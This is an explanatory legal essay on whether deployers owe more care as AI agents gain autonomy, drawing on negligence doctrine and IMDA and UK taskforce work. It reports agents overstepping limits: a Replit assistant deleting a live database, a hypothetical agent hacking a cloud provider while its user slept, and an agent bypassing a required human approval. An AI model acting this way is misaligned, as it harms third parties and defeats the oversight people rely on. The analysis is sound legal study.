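# Whether the duty of care should rise as AI agents are given more autonomy

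## AI agents, deployers and three ways a legal duty can rise

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools, to reach a goal someone has set. A chatbot writes an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent sends the email, changes the database or makes the payment itself. Businesses use agents to write software, deal with customers and run office routines, and some let them work unsupervised for long stretches. An agent's mistake can therefore hurt people who never dealt with it. The deployer is the business or person who puts an agent to work for their own purposes. The debate over the duty of care is about whether deployers owe other people more care when they give an agent more freedom.

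### Who stands behind an agent

In spring 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 people from legal practice, universities, government and technology companies. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises their discussions. They found no agreed definition of an agent, but they identified the features that matter for liability: an agent works with little human intervention, makes its own plan and can change things in the world. In an agent, a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, breaks a goal into steps and chooses the next one. Ordinary software tools carry out that step, for example by searching the web or updating a record. The model then uses the result to choose the following step.

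Suppose a firm that manages apartment buildings uses an AI agent to answer tenants, book plumbers and adjust the heating remotely. During a frost, the agent turns off the heating in the wrong building. A pipe bursts, and water ruins the stock of the bookshop next door. This example involves seven kinds of actor, following IMDA's list.

| Actor | What it controls | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in guardrails | The AI company whose model plans the steps |
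| Tooling provider | How a tool works and who may use it | The maker of the link to the heating controls |
| Platform provider | Terms of use and security of the platform for building agents | The cloud service on which someone built the agent |
| System provider | Choice of tools, order of tasks, features for human approval | The software company that built and sold the agent |
| Deployer | The agent's job, its permissions, extra guardrails, oversight procedures | The management firm |
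| End user | Day-to-day instructions, approvals, monitoring | The employee on duty |
| Third party | Very little | The bookseller |

One company can fill several of these roles, and "developer", used alone, covers both the model developer and the system provider. IMDA's group used "deployer" only for organisations and called a private individual an end user. But an individual who gives an agent her card details and a goal makes the same kinds of choices as a business, so anyone asking who owes care has to consider both.

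The parties in this chain know and control different things. The model developer can shape the agent's basic behaviour but knows little about the buildings it will heat. The management firm knows the buildings and, although it cannot retrain the model, can decide whether the agent may control the heating at all. IMDA's group listed choosing the wrong job for an agent, and failing to test or monitor it, among the errors a deployer can make. The bookseller has no such choices. She also has no contract with anyone in the chain, and generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Her claim therefore depends mostly on tort, the law of civil wrongs between people who may have no agreement with each other.

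### Autonomy, permissions and reliability

The word "autonomy" covers several things in this debate that call for different precautions. One example is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of English legal experts. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, the statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", using the word to cover unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and the user's limited control. Someone could work on the first two problems without changing how often a human checks what the system is doing.

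In a narrower sense, autonomy is how much an agent does between human checks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat this as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They address developers, but deployers and users make the same decision when they choose settings.

There is some evidence of how people decide how much autonomy to give an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and timed how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By default the user must approve every action. New users switched to full automatic approval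 in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. The longest stretches grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that growing trust and bolder tasks played a part alongside better models. These figures come from one company, mostly concern programming, and are already most of a year old.

Permissions are the accounts, data, tools and money an agent can reach, and they limit the harm it can do. IMDA's guidance for organisations, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls them the agent's "action-space" and treats them separately from autonomy. An agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it, while one that operates a whole computer and browser can do nearly anything a person using that computer could do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without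 supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very limited permissions. Another agent might have many tools but ask for feedback before using them.

In Anthropic's data, too, more autonomous actions are not always riskier. The company had its Claude model score actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. The scores are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulations. Still, a rule based only on autonomy would put the heavier burden on the system checks, the less risky of the two.

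Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw their account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. On this account, a reliable agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes in its surroundings, signals when it is likely to fail, and keeps its failures minor. To measure the first of these, they run each task many times and score it (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successes. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A deployer can plan for consistent failure by keeping the agent away from that task, but cannot plan for results that vary unpredictably.

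To assess safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the average severity of the breaches. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time. Across 15 models, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

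More recent models still show a gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Given several tries, the models could solve nearly all of them, but their answers were substantially inconsistent when a question was repeated or its surface details changed slightly. The problems were concentrated in basic visual perception, so the results can't be used directly as error rates for an agent that books plumbers.

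The risk from an agent depends on how these properties combine. Suppose one action in 1,000 does damage, and errors are independent. If someone checks the agent every 10 actions, the chance that it has done damage since the last check is about 1 percent. If someone checks every 200 actions, the chance is about 18 percent. With one harmful action in 100,000, it falls to 0.2 percent even at the longer interval. The agent's permissions then determine how bad the damage is. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. An assistant without permission to delete the database could have made the same error without doing harm.

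### A scale of autonomy and what it leaves out

Researchers have proposed several scales for sorting agents. In a well-known one, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face classify a system by how much of the program the model controls (*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, 2025).

| Level | What the model determines | What it might do for the management firm |
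|---|---|---|
| 0, simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarise a tenant's message |
| 1, router | Which ready-made path the program follows | Send the message to repairs or to billing |
| 2, tool call | Which tool runs, and with what inputs | Fill in and send a plumber's booking |
| 3, multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | Diagnose a fault, change the heating, book a plumber, check the result |
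| 4, fully autonomous agent | The program itself, by writing and running new code | Write software to control a boiler that nobody had connected |

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, Abungu (2026) places OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the agent teams in Claude Code at level 3, and finds no publicly available level 4 agent. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is blurry, because the scale's short description of level 4 is writing and running new code, which coding agents do all the time. Mitchell and colleagues' fuller definition adds that the code goes "beyond predefined constraints", and whether an agent can do that depends partly on how its deployer has set it up.

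The scale also leaves out facts that matter more to a court. An agent that asks permission at every step and one that runs all night can both be level 3. Permissions do not affect the level, because Mitchell and colleagues treat where an agent can operate as a separate property. The error rate does not affect it either. They also conclude that risks to people increase with autonomy, based on reasoning about values such as privacy and safety rather than on accident counts. The example of the unsupervised calculator shows that this cannot be true for every pair of agents. The claim is more plausible when the same agent, with the same permissions and the same job, is given more autonomy.

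Feng and colleagues' own scale more closely reflects human checks on the agent. It has five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate all five with one agent whose model and tools stay the same, so permissions and reliability have to be assessed separately with this scale too.

A higher level of autonomy also doesn't settle who should answer for the agent. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think tank's policy brief, proposes that responsibility should move from users towards developers as autonomy rises, because users lose control. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the UK taskforce saw a similar link in English law, with developers more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. This link is a stronger reason to scrutinise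 developers than to excuse a deployer who chose to give up control they could have kept.

### Four kinds of legal responsibility

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The claimant must establish:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take care towards the claimant or a class of people that includes the claimant.
- **Breach:** the defendant fell below the standard of care, usually that of a reasonable person in the circumstances.
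- **Causation:** the breach caused the harm.
- **Recoverable damage:** the claimant can prove the loss, and it is not too remote from the breach.

Foreseeability means whether a reasonable person would have anticipated the kind of harm that happened. It matters to both duty and remoteness. For a stranger like the bookseller, whether a duty exists at all can be disputed. Singapore's courts also ask whether the parties' relationship was close enough and whether policy reasons count against a duty.

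Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a landowner had to pay after water from his reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. Some members of IMDA's group thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled the water's escape, while others were wary of classing agents as dangerous things.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else. An employer is liable for a wrong an employee commits at work, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee well. The doctrine fits AI agents awkwardly because software is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong.

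Data protection law places duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires controllers to take measures suited to the risk before anything goes wrong. If the management firm's agent reads tenants' messages, the firm will usually be the controller.

### Three claims in one question

Strictly speaking, a person either owes a duty of care or does not. People who want the duty to "rise" with autonomy may mean any of three things.

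The first is that the standard stays at reasonable care, but meeting it requires more precautions in riskier circumstances. A driver who can reasonably do 30 on an empty road must slow to a crawl outside a school at closing time. Likewise, a management firm whose employee approves every heating change the agent proposes may need few other safeguards. If the firm lets the agent run overnight without approval, it may need a minimum temperature that the agent cannot override and an alarm that wakes somebody.

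A second claim is that the standard of care itself should become stricter. In California, a bus company owes its paying passengers the utmost care, while a friend giving someone a lift owes only ordinary care. A similar rule for AI agents could require deployers to take precautions that a reasonable firm would skip as too expensive.

The third is that the deployer should pay even when it is not at fault. A pizzeria hires a driver with a clean record and trains him properly, but he runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Vicarious liability makes the pizzeria pay even though it did nothing wrong, but only because the driver was careless. Strict liability would not require the claimant to show that anyone was careless.

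The three claims give different results when the firm has taken every reasonable precaution and the bookshop floods anyway. Under the first, the bookseller bears her own loss. Under the second, she recovers only if the firm fell short of the stricter standard, and under the third, the firm pays. IMDA's group treated this kind of harm, where everyone had taken the relevant safeguards, as an open problem. So did the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. In 2025 it warned of cases where "no natural or legal person is liable", as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*.

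The first claim requires the least change to the law. Most of IMDA's group thought that existing common law could deal with many cases, with some adaptation. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the UK taskforce's statement of July 2026 found English law generally flexible enough. If more autonomy makes harm more likely or more severe, that is already a reason to expect more precautions under ordinary negligence law. The third claim needs a further argument because it concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. The argument must justify moving the resulting loss from the bookseller to the firm. The most obvious justification is that the firm, unlike the bookseller, chose to run the risk and benefits from it.

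## How negligence law sets the precautions owed for a more autonomous agent

The ordinary standard of reasonable care already calls for more precautions when an agent is riskier. The harder questions are how a court derives a particular precaution from that standard, such as a spending limit or human review of payments, and whether autonomy matters apart from its effect on risk.

### The reasonable person and greater danger

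The test for breach is objective. A court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person in the same position would have done. A property manager's sincere belief that an AI agent needed no supervision does not excuse the manager if a reasonable manager would have known that it did.

But a reasonable person doesn't guard against every risk. In 1947 a batsman at a cricket ground in Cheetham Hill, Manchester, hit a ball over the fence, the top of which was about 17 feet above the pitch. The ball struck a Miss Stone outside her house, just under 100 yards away. Balls had reached the road before, perhaps six times in 38 years, so the club knew it could happen again. The House of Lords still ruled for the club in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). Lord Porter reasoned that an injury must be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it, and that a remote possibility is not enough.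 He observed that nobody could safely drive a car if it were.

The precautions owed depend on how severe an injury could be as well as how likely it is. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), a council garage hand who was already blind in one eye lost the sight in his other eye when he struck a bolt with a steel hammer and a chip of metal flew into it. The council had not given him goggles, and a witness with 37 years' experience had never seen a mechanic wear them for such repairs. A chip was no more likely to hit Paris than the man beside him, but it could leave him completely blind. The Court of Appeal had considered this irrelevant because his existing blindness did not make an injury more likely. The House of Lords disagreed, and the majority restored the judgment in Paris's favour. Lord Simonds accepted that severity mattered but dissented because he thought the trial judge had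 not properly considered how serious the risk was for everyone who did the job.

How severe the harm from an AI agent's mistakes could be depends on who is exposed to them as well as on the agent's permissions. If the management firm knows that a seriously ill tenant lives in one of its buildings, it should take more care over the heating there, even if the agent makes mistakes at the same rate in every building.

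The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, lists three "primary factors" in section 3, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would remove or reduce the risk. English courts weigh much the same things. In *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003), a case about a swimming accident, the House of Lords weighed risk, gravity of injury, cost and social value, according to Mondaq's *The House of Lords restrict occupiers liability for accidents*. In 2020, a court held that a London council had no duty to warn people on a park path about a cricket match beside it. Goudie (2020), in *Liability for Accident in Public Park*, explains that the court had to consider how likely an accident was, how serious it might be, and what measures were available.

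### The Learned Hand test

The best-known statement of this balance comes from an American judge, Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The case concerned a missing human supervisor. In January 1944 men from a tug adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a New York pier. Six barges broke loose, and one, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Her attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak. She sank with her cargo of flour, although nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat.

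The companies behind the tug argued that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving her unattended. Hand reviewed a century of similar cases and found no general rule about when an attendant must be on board. He concluded that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

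*B* < *P* × *L*.

The danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. But Hand also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and that an attendant must be able to go ashore at times. The court decided only that in a busy wartime harbour, with short January days, the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. It did not decide whether someone also had to be aboard at night. Hand put no figures on the variables and offered the algebra to make the idea clearer.

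The ruling on compensation shows that the formula counts only the harm that the missing precaution would have prevented. An attendant could not have prevented the barges from breaking loose, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest he made, but he could have found the leak and called for help. The court therefore let the owner recover in full for the collision but made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* explains to students that the cost in the formula, *B*, is likewise the burden of the particular precaution that the defendant failed to take.

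For each proposed precaution, then, the comparison is:

*B* < expected loss without the precaution − expected loss with it.

Expected loss is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Each further precaution requires a new calculation that takes the existing precautions as given. So if two cheap measures would each prevent the same accident, the second is worth less once the first is in place.

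### An agent that makes payments

Suppose a firm's agent makes 10,000 payments a year without human approval and gets 0.2 percent of them wrong. Each of those 20 errors costs other people 1,000 euros on average, so the expected loss is 20,000 euros a year. An employee could review each payment before it goes out, at a cost of 3 euros. Reviewers would catch 60 percent of the errors, since people miss many errors when they check a system that is usually right. Reviewing every payment would therefore cost 30,000 euros a year and prevent 12,000 euros in losses, so the firm is not negligent if it skips the review.

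The cost of review should be compared with the 12,000 euros of expected loss it would prevent, not with the total expected loss of 20,000 euros. If each review cost 1.50 euros, the annual bill would be 15,000 euros, which is less than the total expected loss but more than the loss that review would prevent.

The firm could spend less by reviewing only the largest payments. Suppose the 500 largest account for half the expected loss. Reviewing them would cost 1,500 euros and prevent 6,000 euros of expected loss, so a reasonable firm would do it. Reviewing the other 9,500 payments would cost another 28,500 euros and prevent only another 6,000 euros of expected loss.

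Suppose the firm widens the agent's permissions to allow much bigger payments, and an average error now costs 10,000 euros. Full review still costs 30,000 euros but now prevents losses of 120,000 euros, so the firm has to do it. A year later the firm moves to a better model that gets only 0.02 percent of payments wrong. Full review then prevents losses of only 12,000 euros again, so the firm can go back to checking the 500 largest payments.

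| Error rate | Average cost of an error | Expected loss a year | Full review (cost 30,000) prevents | Review of the 500 largest (cost 1,500) prevents | Reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | Review the 500 largest |
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 200,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 | Review every payment |
| 0.02% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | Review the 500 largest |

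(All amounts are in euros, and the 500 largest payments always carry half the expected loss.)

A review costs 3 euros and prevents 60 percent of the expected loss on a payment, so it is worth doing when that loss exceeds 5 euros. All the results follow from this threshold. In the first row, the average payment has an expected loss of 2 euros, while each of the 500 largest has an expected loss of 20 euros.

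The agent starts with the same autonomy in every row, because it pays without asking anyone. The required precautions change because the stakes and the error rate change. But more autonomy can also raise the risk. In the first row, suppose an employee used to reconcile the accounts every day, but the firm now leaves the agent alone for a month at a time. A wrong account number that would have misdirected one payment now misdirects several before anyone notices, and the average cost of an error rises from 1,000 to 5,000 euros. The expected loss is now 100,000 euros. Full review would prevent 60,000 of it, while restoring daily reconciliation would prevent 80,000. If reconciliation costs 5,000 euros a year, a reasonable firm would restore it and would then again need to review only the largest payments.

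The people in the example who lose money may have no claim, because courts are reluctant to find a duty of care towards strangers whose loss is purely financial. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that US courts should widen AI developers' duty to cover financial harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Even under that rule, an ordinary slip with an account number might not qualify. The bookseller with the flooded shop is in a better position because her stock is property.

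Reviewers can also do harm. If they wrongly block 100 good payments a year, and each delay costs the payee 50 euros, the benefit of full review falls from 12,000 euros to 7,000. Perry (2024) found very few signs that courts will count the harm that a precaution does to other people. In one of Perry's examples, a news site holds back unconfirmed details about an alleged swindler, which protects him if he is innocent but leaves him free to find more victims if he is guilty. A court that ignored such harm would expect more human review of agents than is good for the people affected.

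### Whether autonomy should itself call for more care

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce treats autonomy as one of several factors in assessing liability. In its view, as Pinsent Masons quotes it, a developer or deployer will very probably be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much will depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, "the level of autonomy" and the supervision that somebody exercised or should have exercised. Under a stricter rule, anyone who deployed an agent above a certain level of autonomy would owe extra precautions, whatever the agent's record.

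One practical reason for such a rule is that a court can use settings and logs to establish how often a person checked an agent, while even the deployer may not know the agent's true error rate. Another is that removing a human check removes a chance to catch mistakes, and an agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone looks again.

The rule would penalise firms for using agents that are safer than the people they replace. Suppose a clerk used to make the firm's payments and got 0.5 percent of them wrong, which cost other people 1,000 euros per error, or 50,000 euros a year. The agent reduces this loss to 20,000 euros. If the law requires full review of the agent's work but not of the clerk's, using the agent costs the firm 30,000 euros more. If that cancels out what the firm would save by switching, it will keep the clerk, and other people will lose 30,000 euros a year more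 than they would with the agent.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is similarly sceptical of treating AI as exceptional, noting that AI systems often outperform people and that human decisions are imperfect too. He argues for targeted changes to tort law and sees the real difficulties in very complex systems and in systems that mostly benefit people other than those who would pay for the harm.

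The firm must still review the 500 largest payments, even though its agent already outperforms the clerk, because the review costs 1,500 euros and prevents 6,000 euros in losses. A deployer can't defend omitting a cheap precaution by showing that somebody else would have done worse.

The comparison also has to cover the conditions in which the clerk and the agent work. The clerk may have sat next to colleagues who asked about odd payments, and some of her mistakes may never have affected anyone outside the firm. A firm that says its agent is safer needs figures for both the agent and the people, and it has to keep the agent's figures current. Ramakrishnan describes foundation models, the general-purpose models on which agents run, as unreliable in many respects but improving extremely fast.

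On these arguments, autonomy is better treated as evidence of risk. It gives a deployer reason to investigate, and especially to find out what errors a human check has been catching before removing it. If the employee who approved payments stopped two serious errors a month, the firm knows roughly how much protection it would lose without her. If she stopped none in a year and the agent can spend only small sums, an extra duty based on autonomy would achieve little. A rule that raises the duty with autonomy is easiest to justify where nobody has such figures, and the figures should take precedence once a deployer can produce them.

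### Liability for not using AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concluded that professionals may also be negligent under English law if they fail to use AI where a competent member of their profession would have used it (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*, 2026). Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) adds that this applies only in some circumstances.

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) discusses the taskforce's example of a radiologist who doesn't use an AI system that is effective at finding tumours. English courts would apply *Bolam*, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what the doctor did, and *Bolitho*, which requires that opinion to withstand logical analysis. A radiologist who reads scans unaided therefore has a defence while respected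 colleagues do the same for sound reasons, such as the tool not having been tested on patients like theirs. The defence weakens as evidence for the tool builds up and practice changes. Even then, a patient would have to prove that using the tool would probably have led to a better outcome, and Clyde & Co point out that it may be hard to recreate what the tool would have produced.

Under the Hand test, the AI system is the precaution the radiologist omitted. *B* is the cost of buying it and learning to use it, and the saving is the harm it would have prevented by catching tumours. Applied mechanically, the same reasoning would make the firm that kept its clerk negligent, because switching to the agent would have prevented losses of 30,000 euros a year. The taskforce did not go that far. Its conclusion concerns professionals and depends on what their competent peers do, so it does not cover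 most businesses that decline to use an agent.

A duty to use AI is hard to reconcile with a duty to oversee it, as Clyde & Co acknowledge. If the system finds tumours more reliably than the radiologist, a radiologist who overrules it whenever they disagree will make the results worse. Yet the taskforce also warned that a professional who fails to oversee a system's output, or doesn't understand the tool well enough, risks being found negligent. The two duties are easier to reconcile if oversight includes more than rechecking scans by eye. A radiologist can choose a suitable system, learn which kinds of scan it handles badly and check those most carefully. The taskforce's statement does not bind the courts, but English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

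### Unknown probabilities and undefined burdens

Real deployers often don't have the numbers that the payments example supplies. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the Hand formula to AI and finds problems with both sides of it.

*P* is hard to estimate because records of failures tend to sit in private logs or behind non-disclosure agreements. Showing that an error rate is low also takes many tests. If errors are independent and the tests resemble real use, *n* trials without an error give 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. An agent that makes 1,000 test payments without an error could still have an error rate of 0.3 percent, which is worse than the 0.2 percent in the example. To show a rate below 0.02 percent, the firm would need about 15,000 payments without an error, which is as many as it makes in a year and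 a half.

The firm only needs to know whether *P* is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. When an error costs 10,000 euros, reviewing an average payment is worthwhile if the error rate is above 0.05 percent, and about 6,000 payments without an error would be good evidence that the rate is lower. When an error costs 1,000 euros, the threshold is 0.5 percent, and about 600 error-free payments would be enough. A deployer who doesn't yet know an agent's error rate can therefore start it on small payments, with review, and widen its permissions as evidence of a low error rate accumulates. That evidence becomes less reliable whenever the developer changes the model.

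This works for frequent small errors but not for rare disasters, which no single deployer will see often enough to count. Htin proposes that deployers report major failures and near misses to a central database, and notes that insurers already have to estimate expected losses to set premiums. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage AI developers from looking for risks and disclosing them, which would keep *P* unknown. To make proof easier for claimants, he suggests that US courts let a case against a developer go to the jury without further evidence of breach when its model does something very like a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety.

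*B*, the burden of precaution, is also difficult to assess when nobody can take the precaution. Htin describes a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from pixel patterns that doctors can't see. No doctor can verify each finding, so the burden of requiring it "effectively approaches infinity". Either the formula breaks down, or the hospital escapes liability because the precaution was impossible.

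That conclusion follows only if the hospital has no precaution available except checking each result by eye. The hospital can also test the system on old scans with known diagnoses, require a biopsy before surgery, or not use the system for some patients. Each of these is an ordinary burden that can be estimated without explaining how the model works internally. The Second Circuit concluded that somebody should have been on board the *Anna C* without establishing whether the barge's lines slipped or snapped. How much harm each precaution would prevent remains uncertain, again because data are missing.

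Htin also worries about hindsight. A court that can't say what the deployer should have done may infer from the accident itself that the precautions were inadequate. This happens in all negligence cases, but Htin thinks it is worse with AI because even a model's developers may be unable to say why it failed, whereas an engineer can examine a sheared bolt and explain what a competent professional would have foreseen. He would therefore define *B* by processes that a court can verify. Records made before the accident also help guard against hindsight. If the payments firm can produce its test results and its reasons for reviewing 500 payments and not 5,000, the court can judge its precautions by more than the outcome.

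Even with good records, some risk remains. In the original example, the firm that reviews its 500 largest payments still leaves other people with an expected loss of 14,000 euros a year, and negligence law does not require the firm to compensate them for it.

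## Whether an agent's unexpected act counts as foreseeable

Negligence law does not hold people liable for harm that no reasonable person would have foreseen. That rule is little help to the management firm when its AI agent turns off the heating in a frost, since burst pipes are an obvious result. But agents also do things nobody asked for or expected. A deployer can then argue that the act was unforeseeable, and this is easier to argue when the agent is less predictable.

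### Risk, type and manner of harm

Foreseeability matters at three stages of a claim. To decide whether a duty exists, a court asks whether the defendant could have foreseen harm to someone in the claimant's position. To decide on breach, it considers how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was. If there was a breach and it caused the loss, the court asks whether the loss is too remote, an issue American courts call proximate cause.

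IMDA's working group distinguished between foreseeing a risk of harm, the type of harm and the manner in which it comes about. The risk matters to duty, and the type (physical injury, say, or financial loss) matters to remoteness. The manner generally doesn't have to be foreseeable. The leading case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it, and two boys went in with one of the lamps. It fell into the hole and caused an explosion that severely burned one of the boys, aged eight. The House of Lords ruled for him because a child playing with a paraffin lamp could foreseeably be burned, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable.

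It can be hard to tell whether an accident was of an unforeseeable type or only happened in an unforeseeable manner. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable, but it treated the eruption as a different kind of accident because it came from a chemical reaction that nobody knew about. The worker lost, although his injuries were burns too. When an AI agent does something strange, the claimant will argue that only the manner of the accident was unforeseeable, as with the exploding lamp, and the deployer will argue that the accident was of a different type, as in *Doughty*.

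In the United States, the outcome depends heavily on whether a judge or a jury decides foreseeability. Judges rule on duty, while juries usually decide breach and proximate cause. A 2011 survey by Jonathan Cardi, cited by Abungu, found that nearly all state courts considered foreseeability when deciding whether a duty existed. Most looked at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk, and only a handful consistently asked whether the defendant's conduct created some general range of harm. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage and leave it to juries. In a state where judges look at the particular injury or risk, a judge who finds an agent's act too strange to be foreseeable can end the case before a jury considers it.

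Abungu also warns that a US claim can fail at proximate cause if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. However, in the case he cites for this, the court considered the injury foreseeable. A collision had derailed a railway engine, which then ran round a circular track and hit a passenger in a second crash.

### How unpredictability could become a defence

Several scholars think autonomy undermines negligence claims. Yavar Bathaee, in Abungu's summary, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what an AI model will do if the people who built it cannot. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland see a problem with breach as well, because if nobody can predict all the ways a system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests or safeguards would be enough. They add that a system's unforeseeable act will often break the causal link between a person's mistake and the injury.

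If courts accepted these arguments in full, deployers would gain a legal advantage by giving their agents more freedom. Suppose one firm lets its agent book plumbers only from an approved list. Another gives the same agent a web browser and a payment card, and lets it deal with faults overnight as it sees fit. The second firm has taken the greater risk, yet it would have the better defence if its agent did something bizarre.

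The rule about the manner of harm blocks part of this defence. IMDA's group considered a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The group reasoned that the company might not have foreseen theft but would have foreseen that a trading agent can lose money, so the type of harm was foreseeable. But bad trades mostly hurt the company and its clients, whereas theft hurts people who never dealt with the company. A court could accept that financial loss was foreseeable and still doubt whether the company owed those people a duty.

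### Alice and the midnight booking

IMDA's group worked through a hypothetical case in which nearly every step of a negligence claim is open to dispute. Company Y supplies a personal assistant agent that operates a computer much as a person would. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may sometimes take unexpected actions, and make users responsible for what the agent does. Alice uses the agent for everyday errands. She gives it a link to a document, stored with cloud provider Z, that contains her name, phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step, such as making a purchase.

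Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent can't open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers to get it. Z, which has industry-standard security, suffers further downtime and loses money. The agent also accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it classed the hack as a high-impact action. It would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up soon.

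The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the companies, or by Alice, could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. They found it harder to say whether the relationship was close enough to meet Singapore law's further requirement of proximity. Even if Y was best placed to prevent the hack, it had no dealings with Z's customers, and a duty to them would come close to a duty to the whole world. But companies intend many people to use their agents, and the public often expects companies to fix security flaws after release. Some members argued that control creates proximity, because whoever decides how an agent works should have the agent's potential victims in mind.

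Y's disclaimer might limit its duty or prevent one from arising. The group worried that if disclaimers had this effect, every company would use them and users would bear all the risk. Z and its customers never agreed to Y's terms, which is a reason to give the disclaimer little weight against them.

**Breach.** The group asked what each party controlled and what it could reasonably have done.

| Party | What reasonable care might have required | Difficulty |
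|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, add guardrails against illegal acts, disclose known gaps | It cannot anticipate every use of the model |
| Tooling provider | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful | Its browser tool worked correctly and carried out the actions the model chose |
| Company Y | Test whether the agent disobeys users or breaks the law, add safeguards if it does, provide ways to oversee it | A general-purpose agent can fail in too many ways to list in a warning |
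| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, as she did, and monitor it | Constant monitoring is a heavy burden |
| Cloud provider Z | Maintain ordinary security, as it did, and perhaps keep agents out | It may not have expected agents to use its service |

One proposal was to judge Alice by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, and by that standard she seems to have been careful. But her safeguard was only an instruction, which the agent was able to disregard. A member of the group described a real case with the same weakness, in which a company's agent had fixed a software bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. A company in Y's position that knew of such cases would have good reason to enforce approval through software that the agent cannot override.

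**Causation.** Even if Alice's instruction had been too vague, the agent's written reasoning suggests that a clearer one would have made no difference, because the agent recognised the instruction and set it aside. Any carelessness by Alice would then not have caused the loss. However, a model's written reasoning can misdescribe how it reached its output, so the court would have to decide how far to trust it. Claims against the companies face a further difficulty, because the model's training, Y's design and Alice's request together led to the hack.

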